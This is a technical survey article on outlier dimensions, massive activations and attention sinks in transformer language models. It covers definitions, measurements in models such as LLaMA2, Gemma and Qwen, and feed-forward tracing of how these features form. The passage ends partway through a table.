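# Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks in large language models

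## What outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are

Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are three related and unusual features of large language models, the neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model represents each piece of its input, called a token, as a long list of numbers. Most of those numbers are small, but a handful are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and they appear in the same positions on the list whatever the text is about. Many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, also put most of their weight on one or a few tokens that contribute almost nothing, usually the first. Both behaviours develop during training without anyone designing them, and most of the released models that researchers have examined show them. Engineers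 know them mainly as a nuisance, because the large values make it harder to run a model with less precise numbers.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Meta's Llama models use and that later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state, which contains 4,096 numbers in LLaMA2-7B. Each coordinate of this vector is a dimension (many papers say "channel" or "feature"), and the value of one dimension at one token is an activation.

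The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on:

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream because it is a running sum. If one block adds a large number to it, that number stays there until a later block adds its negative.

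The formula also shows that the block F reads a normalised copy of the hidden state and not the hidden state itself. This arrangement is called pre-norm, and the usual normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight g:

RMSNorm(h)_j = g_j · h_j / √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 equals 2,000 and all the others equal 0.2, roughly the sizes found in LLaMA2-7B. The root-mean-square is about 31. Ignoring the learned weights, dividing by it gives 64 for the large coordinate and about 0.006 for the others. Without the large coordinate, the others would all have become 1. A single extreme coordinate therefore shrinks all the others. Multiplying the whole vector by ten doesn't change the result, because the division cancels the factor. The blocks thus respond to the direction of the hidden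 state and hardly at all to its overall size, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) stresses. This makes it hard to define what counts as "large".

An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies a token's normalised hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To settle how much token i should draw from token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length. The result is a logit. A causal mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that a token can draw only on itself and on what came before. Then the softmax function turns the logits z into weights:

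weight_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_T))

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Another matrix then maps the outputs of all the heads back into the hidden state.

Under the causal mask, the first token is the only one that every token in the text can attend to. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same whatever text follows.

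The attention cache, or KV cache, stores the keys and values of past tokens during generation so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Quantization means storing or computing a model's weights and activations with fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers.

### Columns, cells and stripes

The hidden states at one layer can be viewed as a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. An outlier dimension is a column with large values for nearly every token. A massive activation is a single enormous value, in a column where most of the other values may be ordinary. An attention sink appears in a different table, one for each head, which lists the attention weight from each token to every other. The sink is a column that holds most of the weight in many of the rows.

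The usual test for an outlier dimension comes from work on running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) counts a dimension as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. These thresholds are practical choices. Handling every dimension that reached 6.0 at higher precision was enough to stop the loss in prediction quality, and the two percentages pick out a single dimension in the paper's smallest model. Outlier dimensions in larger models far exceed the 6% threshold. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters (learned numbers), outliers appeared at about 75% of positions, and about 150,000 outlying values per sequence fell in just six dimensions.

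An older test uses the model's weights rather than its activations. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions at once. They flagged dimensions whose learned normalisation weights, a scale and an offset, were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In the standard-sized BERT, two of the 768 dimensions met this test, numbers 308 and 381. The flagged dimensions had abnormally large values for up to 95% of tokens.

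Under the standard definition, from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. The fifth largest, 157, doesn't qualify because it is only about 785 times the median. The massive activations were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

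To check whether massive activations were just outlier dimensions, the team applied the rule from *LLM.int8()* to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which carried a massive activation. The two do overlap in some models. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large at most others, so it is an outlier dimension that carries a massive activation. They also found a dimension in Qwen3-Next that stands out at token after token, although no activation in the model exceeds 38.5, so that model has an outlier dimension but no massive activations. The two can therefore occur in the same dimension, in different dimensions, or one without the other, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

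### Why the threshold of 100 fails in small models

The 2024 definition was explicitly loose, and it doesn't carry over well to other models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tested the definition on Pythia, a family of research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The smallest model shows the usual pattern, with a few values far larger than all the others, in fixed dimensions across different inputs. Yet those values stay well below 100, and the largest is only 83 times the median, compared with 3,200 times in the 12-billion-parameter model.

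An absolute cutoff is fragile because pre-norm models are largely insensitive to the overall scale of the hidden state. Activations may be around 0.2 in one model and around 20 in another, and the blocks can work equally well with either. The ratio to the median is therefore a better guide, but in Pythia it also grows with model size, so a ratio of 1,000 is not a natural boundary either.

The result also depends on which median the peak is compared with. The 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues uses the median over all tokens in the sequence. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the median within the one token that holds the peak. By that measure, Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the test, because its peak of 7,968 is only about 574 times that token's median of 13.9. But the same paper reports that only a tenth of the model's activations at that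 location exceed 1.37, so the peak would apparently pass easily against a median over all tokens.

Some researchers no longer use a yes-or-no test. Chen and colleagues prefer to report the plain maximum, because anyone quantizing a model has to handle it. McClendon and colleagues take the largest dimension at the sink token and distinguish its size, its ratio to the median, and the root-mean-square size of the token's whole vector. During training, the ratio sometimes rises while the largest activation shrinks, because the median shrinks faster.

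Results also disagree because of how the BOS token is handled. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out that the 2024 measurements left out this token by default, though most models normally receive one. The 2024 paper did confirm that massive activations persist when the token is included, but only in three models.

### Attention sinks and the no-op

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, noticed that above the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, heads attend heavily to the initial token regardless of what it is. In a related Llama model, the pattern persisted when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. They traced this to the softmax, which makes each head's attention weights add up to one. When no earlier token matches the current query well, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the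 first token is the only one available at every position.

A modest gap in logits is enough to concentrate attention on one token. Suppose a token can attend to 100 tokens, and the first has a logit of 8 while the other 99 have a logit of 0. Since e^0 is 1 and e^8 is about 2,981, the first token receives 2981 / (2981 + 99), or about 97% of the attention weight.

Now suppose that the first token's value vector is close to zero. Even with a weight of 0.97, it adds almost nothing to the head's output. The head adds the other 99 value vectors at about a thirtieth of the strength they would have if the first token were absent, so the hidden state barely changes.

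This is called a no-op, after the computing term for an instruction that does nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, documented a case in BERT. One head put nearly all its attention weight on the marker that separates sentences, and on full stops and commas. The value vectors of those tokens were small, so the product of the weights and values was close to zero. On other inputs the same head moved part of its weight to informative tokens, and so updated some hidden states but not others. Bondarenko's team credits the basic idea to two 2019 studies of BERT, by Clark and colleagues and by Kovaleva and colleagues. The 2023 paper adds a proposed link to outliers. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a head can get closer to a true no-op only by widening the gap between its logits. In the example above, raising the weight from 97% to 99.9% takes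 a logit of about 11.5.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than the average for other tokens, which limits how much attention to that token adds to the output. Saying that the sink "does nothing" is still a slight simplification. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same nonzero vector at every position. They therefore describe the sink as a bias, a fixed offset that the model stores indirectly. The two descriptions are compatible if that offset is very small.

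### Counting sinks

Gu and colleagues also introduced the most common measure of attention sinks, the sink ratio, which is the share of a model's heads that have a sink. A head counts as having one if the attention weight on the first token, averaged over all positions in the text, exceeds 0.3.

A head that spread its weight evenly over every token in view would score about 0.07 on a text of 64 tokens, the length Gu's team used. The threshold of 0.3 is about four times that, but it is still a convention. The team says there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and that it chose 0.3 because it is strict and not too sensitive to text length.

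The sink ratio does depend on text length, though. If the first token has logit 8 and all the others have logit 0, the first token gets 97% of the attention weight when there are 99 other tokens but only 23% when there are 9,999, even though the head hasn't changed. Gu's team saw the ratio drift down on longer texts, so they fixed the length. Sink ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same threshold and length.

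In its usual form, the measure also looks only at the first token, so it misses the sink that LLaMA2-7B has at a full stop. It counts heavy attention whether or not the token's content warrants it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets a great deal of attention while carrying little information. The survey gives a different test, which adds up all the attention a token receives and compares the total with the average over tokens, with a suggested cutoff of 1,000 times the average. Because every row of attention weights sums to one, that average is always exactly 1, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. At that cutoff, a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink, so the test cannot detect one in the 64-token texts that Gu and colleagues used.

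### The names and where they came from

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues use "outlier features" for whole dimensions and, a few lines later, for the 150,000 individual values inside them. Bondarenko and colleagues call a value an outlier if it lies more than six standard deviations from the mean. Chen and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, confuse this criterion with the fixed magnitude threshold of 6.0 in *LLM.int8()*. More than 97% of the outliers that Bondarenko's team found in BERT's late layers coincided with separators and punctuation, so they behave more like massive activations than like outlier dimensions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) extends "massive activations" to extreme values in simple image classifiers that have no tokens, so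 the distinction between "a few tokens" and "most tokens" does not apply.

| Authors | Term | What they mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021 | outlier dimensions | dimensions with extreme normalisation weights, large for most tokens |
| Dettmers and colleagues, 2022 | outlier features | outlier dimensions, sometimes the single values in them |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023 | outliers | single values, in BERT mostly at separators and punctuation |
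| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | attention sinks | the tokens that receive the attention |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | massive activations | single extreme values at a few tokens |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | residual sinks | outlier dimensions |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | spike tokens, spike channels | the tokens and dimensions where massive activations occur |
| Fahradyan and colleagues, 2026 | massive activations | a few extreme values in a hidden layer, even in networks without tokens |

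Two separate communities developed the vocabulary, starting with researchers who wanted to understand BERT. After the 2019 work on heads that attend to separators, Kovaleva and colleagues introduced the term "outlier dimensions" in 2021, and Luo and colleagues described such dimensions in the same year. Also in 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported activations of up to 3,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and complained that a few dimensions dominated the standard measures of similarity between representations.

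In 2022 researchers trying to make models cheaper to run took up the subject, and "outlier features" became the common name. The term "attention sinks" came in 2023 from work on generating very long texts with a small cache. That year the programmer Evan Miller also argued in a blog post, "Attention Is Off By One", that the softmax should have an extra 1 in its denominator, so that a head with nothing to attend to could let its weights fall towards zero. Work in 2024 introduced the term "massive activations" and connected the two lines of research by observing that the tokens with the extreme values are typically the same tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention.

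## Measurements across released models

The most direct way to study these features is to run text through a trained model and record its internal values. This requires access to the weights, so outside researchers can do it only with open models. The earliest measurements were of outlier dimensions in BERT and related models.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT-era models

Kovaleva and colleagues applied their weight-based test to six models of the BERT family and found two or three outlier dimensions in each, though they had to loosen the test for two of the models. For BERT-large, they accepted dimensions that stood out in a third of the layers instead of half, and for RoBERTa, they lowered the threshold from three standard deviations to two. They also found outlier dimensions in BART, XLNet and ELECTRA, and something similar in GPT-2.

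Chance during training seems to determine which dimensions become outliers. Google and the software company Hugging Face each distribute a BERT-base with the same design, but the outliers in the two copies are in different dimensions and have different signs. Outliers also vary by layer. In the Hugging Face copy, dimension 308 is large in most layers, while dimension 381 stands out only in layers 7 to 10.

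*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) examines why the value is larger at some tokens than at others. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through BERT-base and compared each token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 with how often the token occurs in a corpus like BERT's training data. Frequent tokens tended to have larger values, and the correlation was much stronger than in randomly chosen dimensions. The correlation peaked in the middle layers for 381 and in the early layers for 308. The overall trend remained when they excluded the markers that BERT places around every text, which are themselves very frequent.

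The values in these dimensions also correlated with the attention a token received. Full stops and commas are frequent, carry little meaning and attract attention, so we can't tell from a correlation which of these properties matters. The word "driven" in the paper's title implies a causal link that this evidence doesn't establish.

The team found two outlier dimensions in an image model but none in a protein model or an audio model. They suggest this is because the latter two have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 units, compared with tens of thousands of tokens in a language model. Their definition counts a dimension as an outlier only if removing it does unusual damage, so it would have excluded dimensions with large values that could be removed without such damage.

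### Model size and prediction quality

Dettmers and colleagues measured ten text-generating models with between 117 million and 13 billion parameters. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced 150,000 outlying values, or roughly 73 per token across all layers. The most common outlier in that model had a median of about −40, while ordinary dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. Most outlier dimensions were one-sided, with large values that were all positive or all negative.

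The table lists the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. "Fairseq" is the software Meta used to train its five models.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% |
| Fairseq | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
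| GPT-2 | 762 million | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Between models of 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters, a 12% increase in size, the outliers spread from 62% of layers to all of them and from 28% of token positions to 75%. (The paper's running text gives 65% and 35% for the smaller model.) This looks sudden when plotted against size, but the smaller model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the larger is from Meta, which used different training software. Meta's series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change could have come anywhere in that range, gradually or suddenly.

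The rise in the number of outlier dimensions looks smoother against perplexity than against model size. Perplexity reflects everything that improves a model's predictions, including its size and the amount and quality of its training data. Meta's model with 1.3 billion parameters is smaller than the largest GPT-2 but predicts text much better, and it has four outlier dimensions while that GPT-2 has two. This pair fits the trend when models are sorted by perplexity but not when they are sorted by size. Across all ten models, the number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves.

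Dettmers and colleagues describe the share of layers with outliers as growing exponentially as perplexity falls. Their ten data points fit this description only loosely. The share drops from 64% to 52% partway through, and its largest jump is still between two neighbouring models, with perplexities of 13.8 and 13.3. Size alone can't trigger the outliers, since Ahmadian and colleagues later trained models with 6 billion parameters that had none.

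### Massive activations in 25 models

A value of −40 is much smaller in magnitude than the thousands that other researchers report, partly because they measure in a different place. Dettmers and colleagues recorded the inputs to the attention and feed-forward calculations, which in a pre-norm model are mostly normalised copies of the hidden state. In 2024 Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden state itself in 25 models, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to LLaMA3-70B.

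They found massive activations throughout this range. In LLaMA2-13B the two largest magnitudes were 1,264 and 781, against a median of 0.4. Mixtral-8x7B reached 7,100 and LLaMA2-70B more than 15,000. These values hardly depend on the input text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. In LLaMA2-7B the average was 2,557 and the standard deviation 141.

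Massive activations appear in only a few dimensions of each model. These are dimensions 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. Mistral-7B, from the same company as Mixtral, also uses 2070. Sun and colleagues took this as a hint that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral-7B, since the dimensions otherwise differ from model to model. Training a model to follow instructions leaves the positions and values largely unchanged, although Mixtral's massive activations at line breaks disappeared.

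The tokens vary more than the dimensions do:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, they also occur at the first full stop or line break.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they can also occur at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "of" and "from". LLaMA2-70B has them at some numerals too, for instance in dates.

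In most of the models, massive activations appear within a single layer. They are present after layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. They then stay nearly constant through the middle of the network, as one would expect of a number added once to a running sum. They shrink in the last few layers; in LLaMA2-7B, the plateau lasts until layer 30 of 32. In Phi-2 and the OPT models, the large values instead build up over many layers.

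Sun and colleagues also compared these locations with the attention patterns. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, immediately after those activations appear. They found the same match in other models, including LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, and concluded that the massive activations attract the attention. This order is consistent with their conclusion, but also with a common cause, such as something about the token's position that produces both. A large, constant value also does not show that the model uses it. Settling either point requires tracing the calculation through the weights or changing the values and measuring the effect.

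### Models that break the pattern

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the search for massive activations in 18 models, with and without the BOS token. OLMo-2-7B had none under the standard definition, although an earlier OLMo model of the same size did. The definition's thresholds are quite arbitrary, so this may mean only that OLMo-2-7B's largest values stand out less.

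Google's Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the BOS token is present, at least on the short test input in the published comparison ("Summer is warm. Winter is cold"). The three Gemma-3 models have them either way, but much larger ones with the token. Their values exceed the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500, so these models had to be run in 32-bit arithmetic. The 2024 survey left out the BOS token by default, and with that setting Gemma-2 would have appeared to have no massive activations.

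In Mistral-7B, a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token changes where massive activations occur. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) report in *House of Cards* that they occur at the first full stop, not the starting word, when the input has no BOS token. Adding one moves them from the full stop to the BOS token.

The largest activation usually plateaus across the middle layers, but in Gemma-2-2B and the three Gemma-3 models it keeps growing with depth. *A Refined Analysis* tentatively attributes this to the models normalising each block's output as well as its input. But all four models come from one developer, so some other feature they share could equally be responsible.

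The link to words with little meaning also has exceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations appeared at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". As found earlier, every model that had massive activations had very few of them, and they occurred in a few fixed dimensions.

### All three features in four recent models

Most surveys look for only one or two of the three features. Qiu and colleagues checked four large open models for all three, using the same input texts for each model. They averaged the attention maps and hidden states over all layers, then sorted the dimensions by average magnitude so that any outlier dimension would appear as a stripe at the edge of the plot.

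| Model | Developer | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | yes, at the first token | yes, above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 | yes, 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | weaker | no, the largest activation is 38.5 | yes, 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | none on real tokens | no | yes |

The entry for sinks in GPT-OSS is uncertain. According to the paper's text, the model has no sinks on real tokens, but according to a figure caption, all the models have sinks to varying degrees. The evidence is averaged pictures rather than a count such as the sink ratio, so a sink in a few heads or layers would be easy to miss.

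In this table, attention sinks and massive activations are both strong in two models and both weak or missing in the other two, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS. Outlier dimensions appear in all four, so they persist despite whatever weakened the sinks. This fits the separation already seen in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

The table can't show whether sinks cause massive activations, massive activations cause sinks, or something else causes both. Qwen3-Next has gated attention and GPT-OSS has learned sinks, and either change could have affected the sinks, the massive activations or both. The four models also differ in size, training data and many other ways.

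### Sinks at other tokens

A sink at any token other than the first is often called a secondary sink. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the sink token in BERT changes with depth. Heads in early layers attend to the marker that opens the text, those in middle layers to the separator between sentences, and those in deep layers to full stops and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

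Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads in Llama and other widely used text-generating models. Other tokens can still be secondary sinks, because a head can give most of its attention to the first token and still give a full stop far more than an equal share. The token positions where Sun and colleagues found massive activations, including a numeral "2" in LLaMA2-70B, also attract attention. It is hard to say how common secondary sinks are across models because the usual sink ratio counts only the first token.

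Whether a token is a secondary sink can also depend on whether the input starts with a BOS token. *A Refined Analysis* trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model and examined its average attention, which concentrated on the BOS token when there was one and split between the first word and the full stop when there wasn't.

### Sinks in images

Image models cut a picture into small patches and treat each as a token. Since they have no causal mask, no patch has the first token's special position, and the sinks tend to fall on background patches with little content. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, in fixed dimensions but at patches that changed from image to image. A third model, MAE, had none, but one dimension, number 927, was large at every patch, so it is another case of an outlier dimension without massive activations.

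Vision-language models pass image tokens and text tokens through the same language model, so they can have sinks in both. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten of these models using photographs in which a box marks the object that the question is about. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times as much attention from the question as the average image token. They counted a model as having visual sinks if these tokens received more than 15% of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest, excluding the first quarter of the network.

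Seven of the ten models passed the 15% cutoff, with visual sinks taking 24% to 81% of the attention to the image. In Pixtral-12B, about one token per image took 76%. The count depends on the cutoff, since Qwen3-VL-2B averages 2.7 visual sinks per image but misses it with a share of 12%. In the seven models with ordinary full attention, a single text token took 40% to 65% of the question's total attention, to text and image together, over the layers the team examined.

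The share of image attention held by visual sinks appears to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder but different language models, and their shares are 2% and 24%. The language model's size matters too, since the share is only 8% in InternVL3.5-2B, which uses a smaller Qwen3 model than InternVL3.5-8B.

Large hidden states were an unreliable sign of visual sinks. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the overall size of a token's hidden state separates sinks from other image tokens, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The average score over the seven models was 80, but the lowest was 25, which means that in at least one model the sinks tended to have smaller hidden states than the other image tokens. In all seven models, however, the sinks' keys pointed towards the key of the main text sink, and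 a score based on that similarity never fell below 99.

The low scores came from Google's Gemma-4 models, where visual sinks seem to have a different origin. Most Gemma-4 layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, so a large image can leave the text sink too far back for the question to attend to. Shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted within that range moved between a third and a half of the question's attention in those layers back to the text. Gemma-4's visual sinks also have value vectors of ordinary size, so they supply most of the attention output in their layers. Visual sinks in the full-attention models contribute almost nothing to the output, although maps of attention weights look much the same in both cases.

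## Tracing how a massive activation forms and attracts attention

Anyone with a trained model's weights can follow a single token through the network and look for the calculation that raises one of its coordinates from an ordinary size to more than 1,000. Sun and colleagues did this for Llama and Qwen models in the first half of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Their main example is LLaMA2-7B, where the jump happens in the feed-forward block of the second of 32 layers. Later tracing work confirms parts of their account and corrects others.

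### A token with nothing else to attend to

Because the first token can attend only to itself, every head passes on the token's own value vector at full strength, and the output of the attention block is

(O_1 V_1 + O_2 V_2 + … + O_H V_H) x

where x is the token's normalised hidden state, V_i is the value matrix of head i, and O_i maps that head's result back into the hidden state. The sum in brackets is one fixed matrix. Queries and keys have dropped out, so the block does the same thing to the first token of every text. At later positions the attention weights depend on the text, and the output mixes the value vectors of several tokens.

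To test whether position alone is enough to produce a massive activation, Sun's team placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens (99.65%) developed massive activations there. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, the share ranged from 98.40% to 99.93%. The same tokens rarely developed them later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their input vectors were still close to their random initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

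A fixed matrix makes different tokens alike only if it pushes nearly all of them towards a common direction, a property its weights acquired in training. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) offers a similar account, in which isolation gives the first token an attention output with a stable direction and feed-forward blocks then amplify it, regardless of the token's meaning.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of isolation in terms of variance. Averaging unrelated numbers reduces their variance, to about 1/n of the original for n equally weighted numbers. Later tokens average over many value vectors, but the first token does not. Li's team ran sequences of random tokens through LLaMA2-7B and measured how much each coordinate of the averaged values varied between sequences. The variation was by far the highest at the first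 position and fell sharply after it.

They then tried to give another token the same property. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a new sink. It also became one when they left the mask alone and moved its attention output further from the average output:

new output = average + λ · (output − average)

The token received more attention as λ increased. Multiplying the whole output by λ, including its average, did not produce a sink, so size alone is not enough. Both interventions also worked in Llama-3-8B. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise reports that variance in the value vectors and hidden states distinguishes the sink token, regardless of the token's meaning.

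The variance account also covers repeated tokens, which position alone would miss. Averaging many copies of the same token leaves the variance unchanged, so a long run of one repeated word should resemble a first token in the next block's input. Li and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier findings that repeated tokens set off massive activations.

Sun's measurements are consistent with both descriptions of the first token, that attention pushes it in a common direction and that it varies more than any other token. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens (their name for tokens with massive activations) still differed before the jump and became nearly identical only after it. The next step needs only a large enough component along one direction, so the rest of the vector can vary.

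Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations in much the same way as the first token. According to Sun and colleagues, the input vectors of these delimiters point in nearly the same direction as the learned weights of the early RMSNorm layers, so multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate gives an unusually large result. Several early heads then attend mostly from the delimiter to itself, regardless of the preceding tokens. In those heads, the delimiter is almost as isolated as a first token, and the same matrices affect it in the same way. This does not explain why only the first full stop or line break develops massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, since every full stop starts from the same input vector.

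### How a feed-forward block squares its input

The feed-forward blocks in these models consist of thousands of hidden units. Unit i takes two dot products with the normalised input x, one with a "gate" vector g_i and one with an "up" vector u_i. It passes the first through a function called SiLU and multiplies the results. A "down" matrix then adds the units into the output, with weight w_ki from unit i to dimension k:

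F(x)_k = Σ_i w_ki · SiLU(g_i · x) · (u_i · x)

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. Sun's team found that at spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changed the direction and length of the vector of gate values only slightly. They therefore replaced SiLU(z) with z:

F(x)_k ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ U_k x, where U_k = Σ_i w_ki g_i u_iᵀ

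This is a quadratic form: doubling x quadruples the output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors s_1, s_2, … with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, and these split the output into separate squares:

xᵀ S_k x = λ_1 (s_1 · x)² + λ_2 (s_2 · x)² + …

In ordinary dimensions of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. In the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so the sum is roughly λ(s · x)². If the learned weights of RMSNorm are counted as part of the gate and up matrices, x always has length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The dot product s · x is then √d times the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors, which gives

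F(x)_k ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation, λ√d cos θ, omits a square and should be λd cos²θ. With 4,096 dimensions, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a vector in a random direction, so the output is about λ. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ, where the printed formula would give 32λ. Because of the squaring, a moderate push from attention can produce an extreme value at one token while its neighbours stay ordinary.

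The large eigenvalue comes from two properties of the weights. For the affected dimensions, the down matrix has abnormally large entries for a few hidden units, and the gate and up vectors of those units are nearly parallel, so the product (g_i · x)(u_i · x) is close to a multiple of (g_i · x)². Sun's team also found that the affected dimensions share nearly the same eigenvector s. One input direction therefore triggers all of them at once, and the eigenvalues alone determine the fixed ratios between their values.

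Li's team found the same mechanism by starting from the weights. They looked for hidden units with unusually long gate and up vectors in this block of LLaMA2-7B and identified unit 7890. The first token's vector aligns with that unit's gate vector, while later tokens' vectors mostly do not. The unit's largest output weights go to a few dimensions, including 2533, one of the two where the 2024 survey had found massive activations.

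*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the jump in Qwen3-4B to the seventh layer and tested that layer's parts by removing them. Without the layer's feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle of the network but faded in deeper layers. Without the RMSNorm before that block, they appeared throughout the network but were much smaller. The learned weights of this RMSNorm contribute to the size because the first token's vector is concentrated in dimensions where those weights are large. The feed-forward block is therefore the main source of the large values, though some other part of Qwen3-4B can produce a weaker version.

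### One input dimension as the switch

The derivation depends on SiLU leaving its input almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this in six models by comparing the vector of gate values at the first token before and after SiLU. They measured the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths, both of which would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. The table also gives the single input dimension they identified as the trigger in each model, and whether it triggers at a high or a low value.

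| Model | Layer of the jump | Cosine | Length ratio | Trigger dimension | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | high |
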